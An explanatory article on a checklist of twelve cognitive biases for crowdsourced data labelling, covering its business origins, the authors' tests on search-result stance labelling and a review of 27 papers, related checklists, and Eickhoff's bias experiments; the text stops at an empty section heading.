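# A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing, by Tim Draws, Alisa Rieger, Oana Inel, Ujwal Gadiraju and Nava Tintarev

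## The twelve questions and how to use them

*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* is a paper by Tim Draws, Alisa Rieger, Oana Inel and Ujwal Gadiraju of Delft University of Technology and Nava Tintarev of Maastricht University. It contains twelve questions for people who pay online workers to label data. Each question concerns one cognitive bias and how the design of a labelling task could bring it out. The authors presented the paper in November 2021 at HCOMP, a leading conference on crowdsourcing research. A month earlier, they had taken a four-page version to a workshop on biased crowdsourced data, whose organisers, Hettiachchi, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), printed it in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop*.

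Crowdsourcing here means giving small paid tasks to many online workers through a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. A requester designs and pays for the task, and crowd workers do it. The judgment a worker attaches to an item is called a label. For example, a worker might label a product in a shop's search results "relevant" or "not relevant", or an article on a disputed question "supports" or "opposes". Because any one worker can make a mistake, requesters collect several labels for each item and merge them. Draws (2023), in *Understanding Viewpoint Biases in Web Search Results*, gives three labels per item as the usual minimum for search results.

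A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to depart from sound judgment when deciding under uncertainty. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in 1974. Boonprakong (2025), in *Quantifying and Understanding the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Human-Computer Interaction*, traces biases to the mental shortcuts that people take in demanding, hurried or ambiguous situations. For labelling, what matters most is that biases are systematic. Merging several workers' labels removes most of the errors caused by occasional misclicks, because those go in all directions, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the workers share.

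By 2021 requesters had many ways to protect the quality of their labels, such as screening workers on their record, hiding test questions among the real ones, paying better and writing clearer instructions. Much of this effort went into catching spammers and unskilled workers, but an honest, attentive worker with a bias passes such checks. Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, record a data set's purpose, contents, collection process and intended uses. Draws and colleagues point out that datasheets and the similar "data statements" that language researchers write usually leave out cognitive biases. Requesters also lacked a procedure for telling which of the many known biases mattered for their task.

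### The business checklist behind it

The authors took all twelve questions from *Before You Make That Big Decision*, a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article by Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, and reworded each one. They did not build the list from studies of crowd workers.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony wrote for executives who must accept or reject a proposal from their staff, such as an acquisition or a new price structure. They hold that people cannot see their own biases, and that knowing about biases in general does little to help, but that people can spot faulty intuition in somebody else. So the executive, who must be completely independent of the team, considers three questions privately, asks the team six, and asks three more about the proposal's forecasts and risks. Each question comes with a remedy. If the team's figures seem to depend on one early estimate, the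 executive has the team recalculate them by another method. If the worst case looks too mild, the team holds a "premortem", in which members imagine that the project has already failed and make up a story of how it happened.

The article's evidence that this works is thin. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,000 large investments, conducted by McKinsey, the consultancy where Sibony was a director. It found that companies that worked at reducing bias earned returns up to seven percentage points higher. But the study covered debiasing efforts in general, and companies that make such efforts may well differ from others in other ways. For the twelve questions themselves, the article has only the stories of three executives, under changed names, who each avoid a serious mistake.

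The table below shows the two versions side by side. The last column gives the example that Draws and colleagues use throughout, a simple task in which workers see a series of products and judge whether each one is relevant to the search query "paella pan".

| Bias | Business proposal (2011) | Labelling task (2021) | "Paella pan" example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-interest | Does the team stand to gain from its own advice? | Do workers have a reason, such as money or reputation, to favour some labels? | Workers earn a bonus for every relevant product they find |
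| 2. Affect heuristic | Has the team fallen in love with its proposal? | Could liking an item sway the label? | A worker marks a favourite brand as relevant |
| 3. Groupthink, or bandwagon effect | Did anyone on the team disagree, and did the others listen? | Can workers see what other people thought of the item? | The page shows earlier workers' votes or customers' ratings |
| 4. Salience | Does the case lean on one memorable success? | Could eye-catching information affect the label? | A title in capitals makes a product stand out |
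| 5. Confirmation | Did the team weigh credible alternatives? | Could preconceptions about the items steer workers? | A worker with a wrong idea of a paella pan looks for features that match it |
| 6. Availability | What would you want to know if you decided again in a year? | Do the items call up stereotypes? | Spanish products seem relevant because paella so readily brings Spain to mind |
| 7. Anchoring | Where did the numbers come from? | Could workers fix on one reference point? | After a run of unrelated goods, an ordinary saucepan passes as relevant |
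| 8. Halo effect | Does the team assume that success in one area carries over to another? | Could irrelevant information influence the label? | A pan suits risotto, so the worker accepts it for paella |
| 9. Sunk cost | Does the team cling to past decisions? | Do workers know at the start how long the task takes and what it demands? | Workers do not know that 50 products await them, and their work gets worse towards the end |
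| 10. Overconfidence | Is the forecast too rosy? | Could workers overrate their skill? | Someone who cannot tell a paella pan from a wok thinks the task easy |
| 11. Disaster neglect | Is the worst case bad enough? | Do workers know what taking part may cost them? | A worker joins on a whim, does badly and loses reputation |
| 12. Loss aversion | Is the team too cautious? | Does the task give workers cause to doubt that they will get fair pay? | Workers suspect that only high scores earn money, and quit early |

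Draws and colleagues describe the biases in the 2011 business checklist and the 2021 crowdsourcing version as practically the same. In several rows, though, the names match more closely than the biases do. Salience in business means reasoning from a memorable precedent, while in labelling it means an eye-catching title or a good photograph. The 2011 availability question is about missing information, but the 2021 question is about stereotypes. Groupthink arises when team members talk to each other and come to agree, whereas crowd workers usually work alone and can only follow a score on the screen. The new questions may be good, but any support the old questions had in boardrooms does not automatically apply to them.

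The saucepan in row 7 is an odd example of anchoring. Anchoring normally means that judgments drift towards the reference point, but here the judgment moves away from it. The saucepan looks more like a paella pan because the products before it looked so little like one, which psychologists would usually call a contrast effect. When the authors tried the checklist on their own task, labelling the opinions in search results, they tested for drift towards the worker's first label. A requester who suspects anchoring should therefore decide which of these two opposite patterns to expect before looking at the data.

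### Do executives' biases carry over to crowd workers?

Draws and colleagues borrow the business checklist because they conclude that the shortcuts behind it apply to crowd workers "just as well" as to executives. They reason that cognitive biases are general patterns in human decisions under uncertainty, and that crowd workers decide under uncertainty because they can rarely be sure that a label is correct.

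This is a good reason to think that the biases can occur in crowd work, but it leaves open how often they occur and how much damage they do. The two settings also differ in ways that should matter. Kahneman and colleagues meant their questions for important, recurring decisions and warned against using them on routine ones. Deciding whether a pan is a paella pan is very routine, which could make the biases stronger or weaker. Quick judgments rely more on intuition, which Kahneman and colleagues see as the source of the trouble, so a title in capitals may influence a hurried worker more than a committee. But a worker on piece rates seems unlikely to get as attached to an answer about a pan as a deal team does to an acquisition.

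Vercammen, Marcoci and Burgman (2021) tested how often workers on a crowdsourcing platform fell for well-known reasoning traps. Their paper, *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets*, came out in March 2021, some months before the checklist. Biased answers were less common than the researchers had anticipated, but where they did occur, pooling the answers of larger groups made the problem worse. This can happen when a bias affects most workers. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each worker independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the wrong one. The majority answer is then wrong about 65 per cent of the time with three workers and about 73 per cent with nine. If each worker's chance of error is 40 per cent instead, the majority of nine is wrong only about 27 per cent of the time, so adding workers helps when a bias affects a minority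 of them.

Vercammen and colleagues studied problem-solving, so their rates may not hold for labelling. Still, their result is a reason to read "just as well" as "possibly too". Draws and colleagues make a similar, weaker claim later in the paper, writing that any of the twelve biases could occur in a crowdsourcing task but need not.

Adapting the checklist from business to labelling also weakened one of the original safeguards. Kahneman and colleagues want a reviewer who had no part in the proposal. A requester who uses the 2021 checklist is looking for biases in strangers, which fits Kahneman and colleagues' reasoning, but is also reviewing a task he or she designed, and whoever wrote the instructions probably finds them clear. The requester could easily fix this by giving the checklist to a colleague, though Draws and colleagues do not ask for it.

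### Distorted labels and missing workers

Most of the questions concern biases that distort workers' judgment and lead to wrong labels. Those on sunk cost, disaster neglect and loss aversion mostly concern who takes on a task and who gives up on it. Draws and colleagues warn that workers who doubt they will be paid may avoid the task or drop out early, leaving the requester with a skewed group of participants or too few to finish the job. Even if the remaining workers judge well, the data can suffer because they differ from those who left. Overconfidence affects both participation and judgment, since it brings unskilled people into the task and keeps them from noticing that their labels are poor. Draws and colleagues connect it with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with little ability at a task tend to overrate how well they will do.

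Some of these problems are arguably not cognitive biases. A worker who leaves because the pay looks doubtful may be making a sensible choice. The sunk cost fallacy, strictly speaking, means continuing with something because of what one has already put in. That can explain why bored workers keep labelling badly, but not why others quit halfway through, which the authors place under the same heading. They also classify "satisficing", doing the least work that will pass, under self-interest, although a worker in a hurry may not prefer one label over another. These objections are mainly to the classification, and the practical advice is still sound. Requesters should state the expected duration in the task description and explain on what grounds they will reject work. Both are easy to do, and workers have a fair claim to the information whether or not it improves the labels.

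For ten of the twelve questions, "yes" is the worrying answer. For questions 9 and 11 it is "no", because problems can arise when workers do not know how long the task takes or what they may lose by taking part. Anyone who simply counts the "yes" answers will therefore score those two backwards. Question 8 is too broad. Nearly every item comes with some irrelevant information that could conceivably influence a label, so an honest requester will answer "yes" almost every time. The authors broaden it further by including the decoy effect, where an irrelevant third option shifts the choice between two others, and the ambiguity effect, where missing information shifts the choice.

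### Assess, mitigate, document

The best time to go through the questions is before collecting any data, while the requester can still change the task. A worrying answer means only that a bias might be present. Draws and colleagues say the requester can then assess whether the bias actually affects the workers, mitigate it, or document it for later users of the data.

The paper illustrates assessment with the affect heuristic. Suppose a requester suspects that workers call a product relevant to "paella pan" because they like it. The requester adds a question to the task about how much they like each product. The requester can then compare the labels of well-liked and little-liked products, or test statistically whether liking and relevance are correlated.

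A link between liking a product and judging it relevant would not prove that the liking biased the judgment. A worker who knows about pans may like a product because it is a proper paella pan, in which case its relevance causes the liking. To distinguish the two explanations, the requester needs some products whose relevance is already known, and can then check whether workers make more mistakes in favour of the ones they like. Draws and colleagues concede that any such measure only approximates the true influence of a bias. They recommend combining several measures and reading through some individual cases by hand.

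Draws and colleagues knew of no standard test for any particular bias in crowdsourcing, so the requester has to devise one and decide what result will count as bias. An ordinary significance test can reveal a pattern, but if it finds none, there may just be too little data. They therefore suggest adding a Bayesian test, which yields a Bayes factor, the number of times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no link" means that the data are five times as probable under the hypothesis that liking and relevance are unrelated as under the hypothesis that they are linked. Twenty workers with 50 labels each do not provide 1,000 independent observations, so the requester may also have to summarise each worker's labels before running the test.

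A requester can mitigate a bias by changing the task, the items or the workers. To reduce the bandwagon effect, for example, the requester can remove customer ratings from the page. If the task is difficult, it may help to require better qualifications or to leave out ambiguous items, although leaving items out also narrows what the data set covers. When the paper appeared, experiments by Carsten Eickhoff and by Christoph Hube, Besnik Fetahu and Ujwal Gadiraju had explored remedies for four of the twelve biases: groupthink, anchoring, the halo effect and confirmation bias. For the other eight, requesters have to improvise their own remedies. Draws and colleagues advise measuring the bias along with any remedy, to see whether the remedy worked.

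When the data already exist, the requester can only document biases, by adding the checklist to the datasheet as a separate section and discussing the possible influence of each bias. The workshop version in Hettiachchi and colleagues shows how the three actions fit together for a task in which workers label the viewpoints of search results. A requester who suspects salience bias and confirmation bias checks whether workers rate results with capitalised titles as more extreme, and whether their labels follow their own opinions, which requires an extra question about those opinions. The requester then tries to reduce any bias found and reports it in the paper or the data documentation, so that later users can decide how far to rely on the labels.

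*On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) provides a checklist for the rest of what such a report needs. Ramírez and colleagues analysed 171 papers and interviewed ten experts to find out what researchers report about experiments on crowdsourcing platforms and what they leave out. To help others repeat and judge an experiment, they grouped the details worth reporting under six headings: requester, experimental design, crowd, task, quality control and outcome. They did not cover ordinary labelling jobs, though they expected the reporting problems of experiments to include most of those that labelling has. Draws and colleagues propose also reporting cognitive biases. They observe that some details on such checklists, including the rejection criteria, should go to workers during the task as well as to readers afterwards.

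### Limits and later versions

Draws and colleagues say that the list is unlikely to be complete and that it doesn't prescribe how to measure or remedy each bias. The second limit is more serious, and is a step back from the 2011 version, which gave a remedy for every question. In the workshop version, they wrote that using the checklist to guide assessment, mitigation and documentation could "strongly improve" the quality of human-labelled data, but this depends heavily on remedies that the requester must find elsewhere or invent.

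The procedure also takes time and money, because extra questions lengthen the task and fine-tuning delays it. Draws and colleagues don't estimate how much, but they argue that quality should be any requester's primary aim, especially when the data may greatly affect people's lives. A requester with a fixed budget will still want to know whether the money would be better spent on more workers. Under majority voting, that probably depends on how many workers share the bias.

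Removing a bias is not always an improvement. Draws and colleagues mention that requesters sometimes use groupthink on purpose to get workers to collaborate, and that this can raise the quality of the data. In the same workshop proceedings, Gianluca Demartini, Kevin Roitero and Stefano Mizzaro went further and argued for managing bias instead of removing it by default. Their main example is an image search for "nurse" that returns 870 women and 130 men. They would show the user those numbers and offer a rebalanced list, since a silent correction could mislead someone who wants to know how many nurses are men. Their example concerns an imbalance between groups in search results rather than a worker's mental shortcuts, but the same reasoning supports documenting both kinds of bias, because later users can adjust for a bias only if somebody has recorded it.

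Unlike the business original, the crowdsourcing checklist is publicly available on the Open Science Framework, a site for sharing research materials, where anyone may suggest changes. The authors expected the list of biases to grow with new research. Two years later, in his doctoral thesis of December 2023, Draws reprinted all twelve questions unchanged and still referred readers to the online repository for the latest version.

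## The authors' own tests of the checklist

Draws and colleagues tried out their twelve questions on a labelling task of their own, and then on 27 studies published at HCOMP. In the labelling task, the labels improved a great deal between two rounds of data collection. This is the closest the paper comes to showing that the checklist works, though the checklist may have had little to do with the improvement.

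### Labelling opinions in search results

The workers judged what stance web pages take on disputed questions. Researchers need such labels to measure, for example, whether a search engine favours one side of a debate. The authors had retrieved results from Bing on nine questions, including whether zoos should exist, whether homework is beneficial and whether obesity is a disease. Each worker got one question at random and saw a set of results for it, each with a title, a snippet of text and a link. The worker rated each result from -3 ("strongly opposing") to +3 ("strongly supporting"), or marked it as irrelevant or as taking no view. The set also included attention checks, which told the worker which option to select.

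Before collecting any labels, the authors went through the checklist and picked three biases. Confirmation bias would lead workers to read their own opinions into the pages, especially ambiguous ones. Anchoring would pull later labels towards the first one. The halo effect, as they used the term here, would make workers with strong preconceptions about a subtopic or a website too quick to label a page as taking one side, making their labels more extreme. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that other biases on the list, such as the affect heuristic, could arguably have affected the labels too, and say they kept to three for conciseness.

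The authors ran a pilot on two of the nine questions, zoos and social networking sites. To test for bias, they also asked workers for their stance on the topic and how much they thought they knew about it. Workers earned $2, plus $0.50 if they opened at least half of the links and passed both attention checks. Nearly all results received three labels. The authors then changed the task and ran it again on all nine questions.

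| | Pilot | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 2 | 9 |
| Search results | 643, everything retrieved on the two topics | 480, picked by hand for their clear opinions |
| Workers | 109 | 56 |
| Who could take part | US workers with at least 95% of past work approved | Workers from more countries with over 98% approved and Amazon's "Master" status |
| Labels | 1,994 | 1,499 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.21 | 0.79 |
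| Correlation of own stance with average label | 0.27 (Bayes factor 12.49 for a link) | -0.07 (2.31 for no link) |
| Correlation of first label with average of later ones | 0.31 (195.33 for a link) | 0.04 (3.31 for no link) |
| Halo effect | None found (4.61 for no effect) | No test reported |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between labellers. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Observed disagreement is the average distance between labels for the same page, and expected disagreement is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from the whole data set. In the pilot, workers' labels for the same page differed 79 per cent as much as randomly drawn labels did. In the second round, the figure was 21 per cent.

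The Bayes factors compare "some correlation" with "no correlation". Since "some correlation" covers many possible sizes, the analyst has to decide beforehand how plausible each size is, and the result depends partly on that choice. Multiplying the prior odds of a hypothesis by the Bayes factor gives its odds after the test. After the pilot, a reader who started at even odds would be about 93 per cent sure that workers' own stance and their labels were linked, and more than 99 per cent sure of a link between first and later labels. After the second round, a reader again starting at even odds would be only 70 and 77 per cent sure that there was no link. Draws and colleagues use a conventional scale on which the pilot's 12.49 is "strong" evidence and its 195.33 "extreme". On the same scale, the second round's 2.31 is "anecdotal" and its 3.31 just reaches "moderate".

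The pilot correlations are also fairly small. The two measures share about 7 per cent of their variation (the square of the correlation) for workers' own stance and about 10 per cent for the first label. Even if both correlations reflect real biases, most of the pilot's disagreement must have had other causes.

### Other explanations for the pilot's correlations

A correlation between first and later labels can arise without any anchoring. The pilot pooled workers on two topics, and the two sets of pages may have leaned in different directions. In an invented example, eight workers label every page correctly, using only -1 (against) and +1 (in favour). Four of them get zoos, where three quarters of the pages are against, and four get social networks, where three quarters are in favour. Three of the zoo workers happen to start with a -1 page and one with a +1 page, and all four average -0.5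 over their remaining pages. Three of the social network workers start with a +1 page and one with a -1 page, and all four average +0.5 over the rest.

Within each topic, the first label is unrelated to the later ones, but across all eight workers the correlation is 0.5, well above the 0.31 in the pilot. The correlation with workers' own stance could also come from differences between the topics. If workers liked zoos better than social networks, and the pages leaned the same way, workers' stances would correlate with their labels even if every label were correct.

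Draws and colleagues report no analysis that separates the two topics, so their results don't rule this out. The second round is some evidence against it, because nine topics that leaned in different directions should also have produced a correlation, unless picking pages by hand happened to balance the two sides. Their data are online, so anyone could check by comparing first and later labels within each topic.

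Differences between workers would distort the anchoring test even with a single topic. Someone who reads every page a little too favourably will give a high first label and high later ones. Confirmation bias produces the same pattern, so the anchoring test partly picks up what the other test was meant to measure. To isolate anchoring, a requester could choose at random whether a worker starts with a strongly opposed or a strongly supportive page, then check whether the later labels shift in the same direction. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) took another approach with labels for Bing, testing whether the influence of early labels fades over a session.

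The failure to find a halo effect is not very informative either. The authors measured the gap between each worker's highest and lowest labels, and compared workers who rated their own knowledge highly with those who did not. Workers in the pilot gave an average of about 18 labels each. One -3 and one +3 produce the widest possible gap, however moderate the other 16 labels are, so the measure could easily miss a general tendency towards extreme labels.

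### Why the second round went better

After the pilot, the authors found that workers mostly agreed on pages with titles like "Why Zoos Are An Important Part Of Responsible Wildlife" and disagreed more on ones like "Are Zoos Good Or Bad For Animals/Wildlife?". They suspected that ambiguous pages were the main source of bias and that they had underestimated how hard the task was. They therefore kept only pages they judged clear themselves and required workers to have a better record. This left far fewer eligible workers, so they opened the task to other countries where most people speak English as a first or second language, such as Australia and Germany.

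The pages, workers, countries and topics all changed at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Better workers or clearer pages may account for most of the improvement, and a requester who copied only one of these changes might see much less benefit.

Choosing clear pages can raise alpha even if the workers get no better. In another invented example, every label misses the page's true stance by exactly one point, up or down with equal probability. Half of the pages are balanced (0), a quarter stand at -2 and a quarter at +2. Analysts often measure disagreement by the squared gap between two labels. Here that gap averages 2 for labels of the same page and 6 for random pairs of labels, so alpha is 1 - 2/6, or 0.67. If the balanced pages are dropped, the average stays at 2 for the same page but rises to 10 for random pairs, because only pages at -2 and +2 remain, and alpha rises to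 0.80. In the real task the effect was probably larger, since the pages the authors dropped were also the ones workers found hardest. They could have estimated the effect by calculating alpha for only the clear pages in the pilot, but they don't report that figure.

If the second round had equal numbers of pages per topic, the selection also kept only about 107 pages on the two pilot topics, or one in six of the original 643. Selecting pages this way may be fine for a study that needs examples of clearly opinionated pages. But it works poorly for measuring whether a search engine's results lean to one side, which Draws and colleagues give as a use for such labels, because real search results include many hedged and ambiguous pages that still need labels.

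The disappearance of the two correlations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second round had about half as many workers. If the true correlation were 0.3, a standard test would detect it about nine times in ten with 109 workers but only about six times in ten with 56. The change between the rounds is also uncertain. If each worker is treated as one observation, the drop from 0.31 to 0.04 could fairly easily be due to chance (p is roughly 0.1), and the drop from 0.27 to -0.07 is only just significant. Draws and colleagues cautiously describe their conclusion as a lack of evidence for the two biases. Draws adds in his thesis that this study, unlike most of the others there, was not preregistered, so the team did not publicly commit to its hypotheses and tests before collecting the data.

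It is also unclear what the checklist contributed. It prompted the authors to ask workers about their opinions and knowledge, and to test for bias. But most requesters would have seen from an alpha of 0.21 that something was wrong, and they could have found the ambiguous pages by looking at where workers disagreed. Clearer items and better-qualified workers are standard remedies for noisy labels, whether or not anyone suspects a cognitive bias.

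### The review of 27 papers

The second exercise was meant to show that the checklist applies to many kinds of task and that researchers rarely consider these biases. Draws and his colleagues took papers from the HCOMP conferences of 2018, 2019 and 2020. A paper qualified if it reported an online crowdsourcing study in which paid workers labelled or evaluated items by choosing from fixed answers rather than writing freely. Three of the checklist's authors tried out these criteria on 16 papers until they agreed on how to apply them. The team selected 27 papers, only four of them from 2018.

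The same three people then read every paper and answered yes or no for each of the twelve biases, with the majority deciding. They marked salience bias in 25 papers (93 per cent), anchoring in 22 (81 per cent) and the halo effect in 21 (78 per cent). The biases they marked least often were self-interest, in eight papers (30 per cent), loss aversion, in six (22 per cent), and groupthink, in four (15 per cent). They judged that eight of the 27 papers discussed the biases marked in them at least in part. Some of those eight were about bias, such as a study of human bias in hiring by Andi Peng and colleagues.

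A "yes" meant that the raters saw good reason to think the bias might have affected workers, or, as Draws and colleagues also put it, that they could not rule it out from the description of the task. The second standard is much easier to meet than the first, and it makes the result depend on how fully a paper describes its task. If a paper does not mention whether workers knew the length of the task in advance, a rater can hardly rule out the sunk cost problem, even if the workers did know. So the 93 per cent for salience bias is the share of papers in which that bias was conceivable, and it cannot support the paper's stated aim of showing that cognitive biases are "often impactful". The finding that most of the papers did not discuss such biases is better supported, since a reader can check it in their text.

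The authors did not publish which biases they had marked in which paper, because they did not want to discredit other people's work, so nobody outside the group can check the individual verdicts. They also published no figure for how often the three raters agreed, although they had calculated one for their crowd workers. Three raters choosing between two answers always produce a majority, so the results would look the same whether the raters split two to one on a bias in every paper or were unanimous. All three had also helped to write the checklist, so the exercise gives no indication of whether other people would understand the questions in the same way.

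The raters also marked 171 biases in 27 papers, or just over six of the twelve per paper, which is a lot to measure and remedy on an ordinary budget. The authors pursued only three in their own task. A question answered "yes" for 25 of the 27 papers hardly separates one task from another. The questions on groupthink and self-interest seem to distinguish tasks better, probably because they concern things a requester can see in the design, such as whether the page shows other people's ratings or the task pays a bonus for certain answers.

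### A longer list, with remedies

Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Fact-Checking and Their Countermeasures*, took the opposite approach and began with as many biases as they could find. They merged several existing lists, including one on Wikipedia with 227 entries, into a list of 221. Two of the researchers independently searched it for biases that could arise when somebody judges whether a statement is true, and settled their disagreements by discussion. A third then reviewed the result. They kept 39 biases, gave an example of how each might arise in fact-checking, and added 11 countermeasures.

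The longer list includes biases that matter for many tasks today but are missing from the checklist. One is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's suggestion even when one's own judgment was right. Another is the framing effect, where people react differently to "60 per cent survived" and "40 per cent died". The countermeasures also fill a gap that Draws and colleagues acknowledge in their own list. Soprano and colleagues sort them by when a requester can use them. Before the task, requesters can train workers and write clear instructions. During the task, they can have workers give evidence for their judgments, discuss them with each other or revise them. Afterwards, they can merge the labels of several people.

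This is more help than the checklist gives, but less than a reader might expect from the numbers. The review's table lists specific countermeasures for only 13 of the 39 biases. For the others, including confirmation bias and the affect heuristic, a requester has to rely on five measures aimed at bias in general, such as training and a varied group of workers. Some remedies can also backfire. In studies that Soprano and colleagues cite, asking for evidence reduces anchoring and framing effects, but it may make people cling to their original belief. Giving people more time seems to weaken the bandwagon effect, but overthinking can strengthen anchoring.

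The main drawback of the longer list is that it takes more work to use. Soprano and colleagues wanted to miss as little as possible, so they kept biases that seemed fairly unlikely to occur, and they found no fact-checking literature to support their examples for 16 of the 39. A requester who can't rule out half of a list of twelve would probably be left with far more biases to deal with from this one. Working through 39 biases may be worthwhile for a fact-checking organisation that sets up its procedure once and uses it for years, but even twelve questions are a lot for someone who wants a few hundred products labelled within days.

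Soprano and colleagues ran no experiments to test how the biases influence judgments or how well the countermeasures work, and they name this as a limitation. They sketch a way to test a remedy for anchoring. Two groups would judge whether statements are true, each seeing a possible anchor before every judgment, but only one group would have to revise its judgments before submitting them. The difference between the groups would show how much revision helps. In his doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023), Soprano calls identifying and describing the biases a necessary first step that is "not sufficient on its own".

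### Testing the checklist in use

The same kind of comparison would work for the checklist as a whole, but nobody appears to have published one. Researchers could give the same labelling job to several dozen requesters and let a random half use the checklist. The other half would spend as long improving their task however they liked, since extra thought alone might help. Similar groups of workers would then complete all the versions, on items whose correct labels the researchers already know. Agreement between workers would not be enough to measure success, because workers who share a bias can agree on the wrong label.

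Without such a trial, the workshop version's claim about better labels rests on a single task in which the authors changed several things at once. A trial would be fairly expensive, and its absence is no reason to think that the checklist fails.

Two years later, Draws included a chapter on the checklist in his thesis, repeating the two exercises and the limitations from the paper. In the next chapter, he writes that it is still unclear which worker traits and cognitive biases generally matter when people label disputed content, and he reports a new study of fact-checking. He presents that study as another demonstration of the checklist, but it was meant to find out which biases are associated with wrong labels, and it did not compare tasks designed with and without the twelve questions. In his closing chapter, he recommends the checklist to requesters as a way to improve their data. His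 suggestions for future work on crowdsourcing concern cost and difficulty, such as having software prepare the items or asking workers to give reasons for their labels, and do not include a test of the checklist.

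## Experiments on bias in crowd workers' judgments

Researchers have tested several of the checklist's biases one at a time, which is easier than testing the checklist itself. An experimenter gives crowd workers items that experts have labelled, varies the conditions and counts the mistakes. Eickhoff (2018) did this for four biases in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, and *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* cites his results as evidence that biases lower the quality of labels.

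### Interfaces that provoke a bias

Eickhoff asked crowd workers to judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic. The documents were web pages, news reports and medical articles that experts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had labelled for the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running series of tests of search systems. In the neutral version of the task, workers saw a topic and the title and text of one document, and chose "relevant" or "not relevant". About 80 per cent of their labels matched the experts'. Eickhoff then created four other versions, each meant to bring out one bias.

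The anchoring version (question 7 on the checklist) had two stages. Workers first saw only the document's age, its length and an unexplained random number called the "k-Index". They had to guess from these whether the document was relevant, and 49 per cent of the guesses were right. Then they saw the title and text and could change their answer. Accuracy rose to 67 per cent, compared with 81 per cent among workers who got all the information at once. One would expect this result if workers stuck to their first guess about 44 per cent of the time and otherwise judged the document afresh.

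When Eickhoff reversed the order and showed the text first, accuracy was as high as with a single stage, so having two stages does not itself reduce accuracy. But in the original order, workers may have kept their guesses simply to save effort. The reversed test cannot rule this out, because workers who answer well the first time lose no accuracy by keeping their answers. If effort was the reason, the problem belongs under question 1, where the checklist lists "satisficing".

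Eickhoff's anchor was also within a single item, whereas Draws and colleagues, in their case study on search results, looked for drift from one item to the next. Toker, Sarne and Schler, in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, found this drift when people labelled the sentiment of one review after another, and Thomas and colleagues looked for it among Bing's judges. Toker and colleagues reduced the drift by starting people on a small set of reviews, which had to be chosen carefully.

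To test the bandwagon effect (question 3), Eickhoff showed workers a made-up count of how many of ten earlier workers had judged the document relevant. The higher the count, the more often workers judged the document relevant, whether or not it was, though a roughly even split made little difference. When he showed the real earlier votes instead, accuracy fell from 80 to 76 per cent because later workers followed early mistakes. Showing earlier votes also undermines the practice of collecting several labels per item, which relies on workers making their mistakes independently.

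The other two versions test the ambiguity and decoy effects, which question 8 also covers. To test the ambiguity effect, Eickhoff added the same three uninformative facts to the page. Workers called 59 per cent of documents relevant when the facts were complete, about the same as without them, but only 44 per cent when the page listed them as "unknown". He advises requesters to leave out a field if some items lack a value for it.

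In the decoy test, workers ranked three documents on the same topic. One was relevant, one was irrelevant, and the third was either a worse document that resembled the irrelevant one or an irrelevant document unlike the other two. Workers ranked the irrelevant document first 35 per cent of the time when the similar but worse document was present, and 12 per cent of the time when the dissimilar one replaced it. Several studies that Eickhoff cites found people more reliable at comparing documents than at grading them one by one. A requester who switches to comparisons for that reason should pay attention to which items appear together.

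### The damage to search systems

Eickhoff next collected labels on a larger scale, using 500 topic-document pairs from each of nine editions of the conference. He reports a total of 135,000 labels, but the factors he lists (nine editions, five designs, 500 pairs and three workers) multiply to 67,500.

He used these labels to rank search systems that had competed at the conference, then checked how closely the order matched the one based on expert labels. He also trained new ranking programs on the labels and scored their results from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing relevant documents near the top. The table gives the scores for LambdaMART, the stronger of his two trainable programs in most cases. The correlations are averages over the eight editions for which he had the competitors' results.

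| Source of labels | Checklist question | Match with expert labels | Correlation with expert ranking of systems | Trained ranker: web, medical, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | | | | 0.34, 0.32, 0.38 |
| Neutral design | | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28, 0.24, 0.32 |
| Decoy | 8 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.23, 0.22, 0.26 |
| Ambiguity | 8 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.25, 0.21, 0.26 |
| Bandwagon | 3 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.25, 0.23, 0.28 |
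| Anchoring | 7 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.22, 0.16, 0.21 |

Anchoring reduced accuracy the most and was the only bias to do so significantly in all nine editions. The ambiguity and bandwagon designs each did so in six, and the decoy design in five. The decoy result is harder to compare with the others because workers in that design ranked three documents instead of judging one.

A ranker trained on anchored labels scored lower in all three collections than BM25, a standard formula that needs no training and scored 0.24, 0.21 and 0.25. Replacing expert labels with neutral crowd labels lowered the ranker's score by 0.06 to 0.08, and replacing the neutral labels with anchored ones lowered it by another 0.06 to 0.11. Removing every bias in the table would therefore still leave a large part of the loss.

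Eickhoff also merged the labels from the four biased designs by majority vote, which gave an accuracy of 0.69, no better than most of the designs had alone. If the designs had led to mistakes on different documents, the merged labels would have had an accuracy of about 0.76. Many of the mistakes must therefore have been on the same documents, perhaps because those were hard to judge under any design.

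All these figures come from pages that Eickhoff designed to provoke a bias. Few requesters ask for a guess before showing the document, or print a meaningless number beside it. The experiments show that a bias can do serious damage, but not how often it affects ordinary tasks. Eickhoff thought that bandwagon and decoy effects could easily arise by accident, and he left tests of existing data sets to future work. The workshop version of the checklist, printed by Hettiachchi and colleagues, cites him among those who have shown how to mitigate biases, but he didn't test remedies in the usual sense. His neutral design merely lacked the features he had added to the others.

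### Opinions and neutral wording

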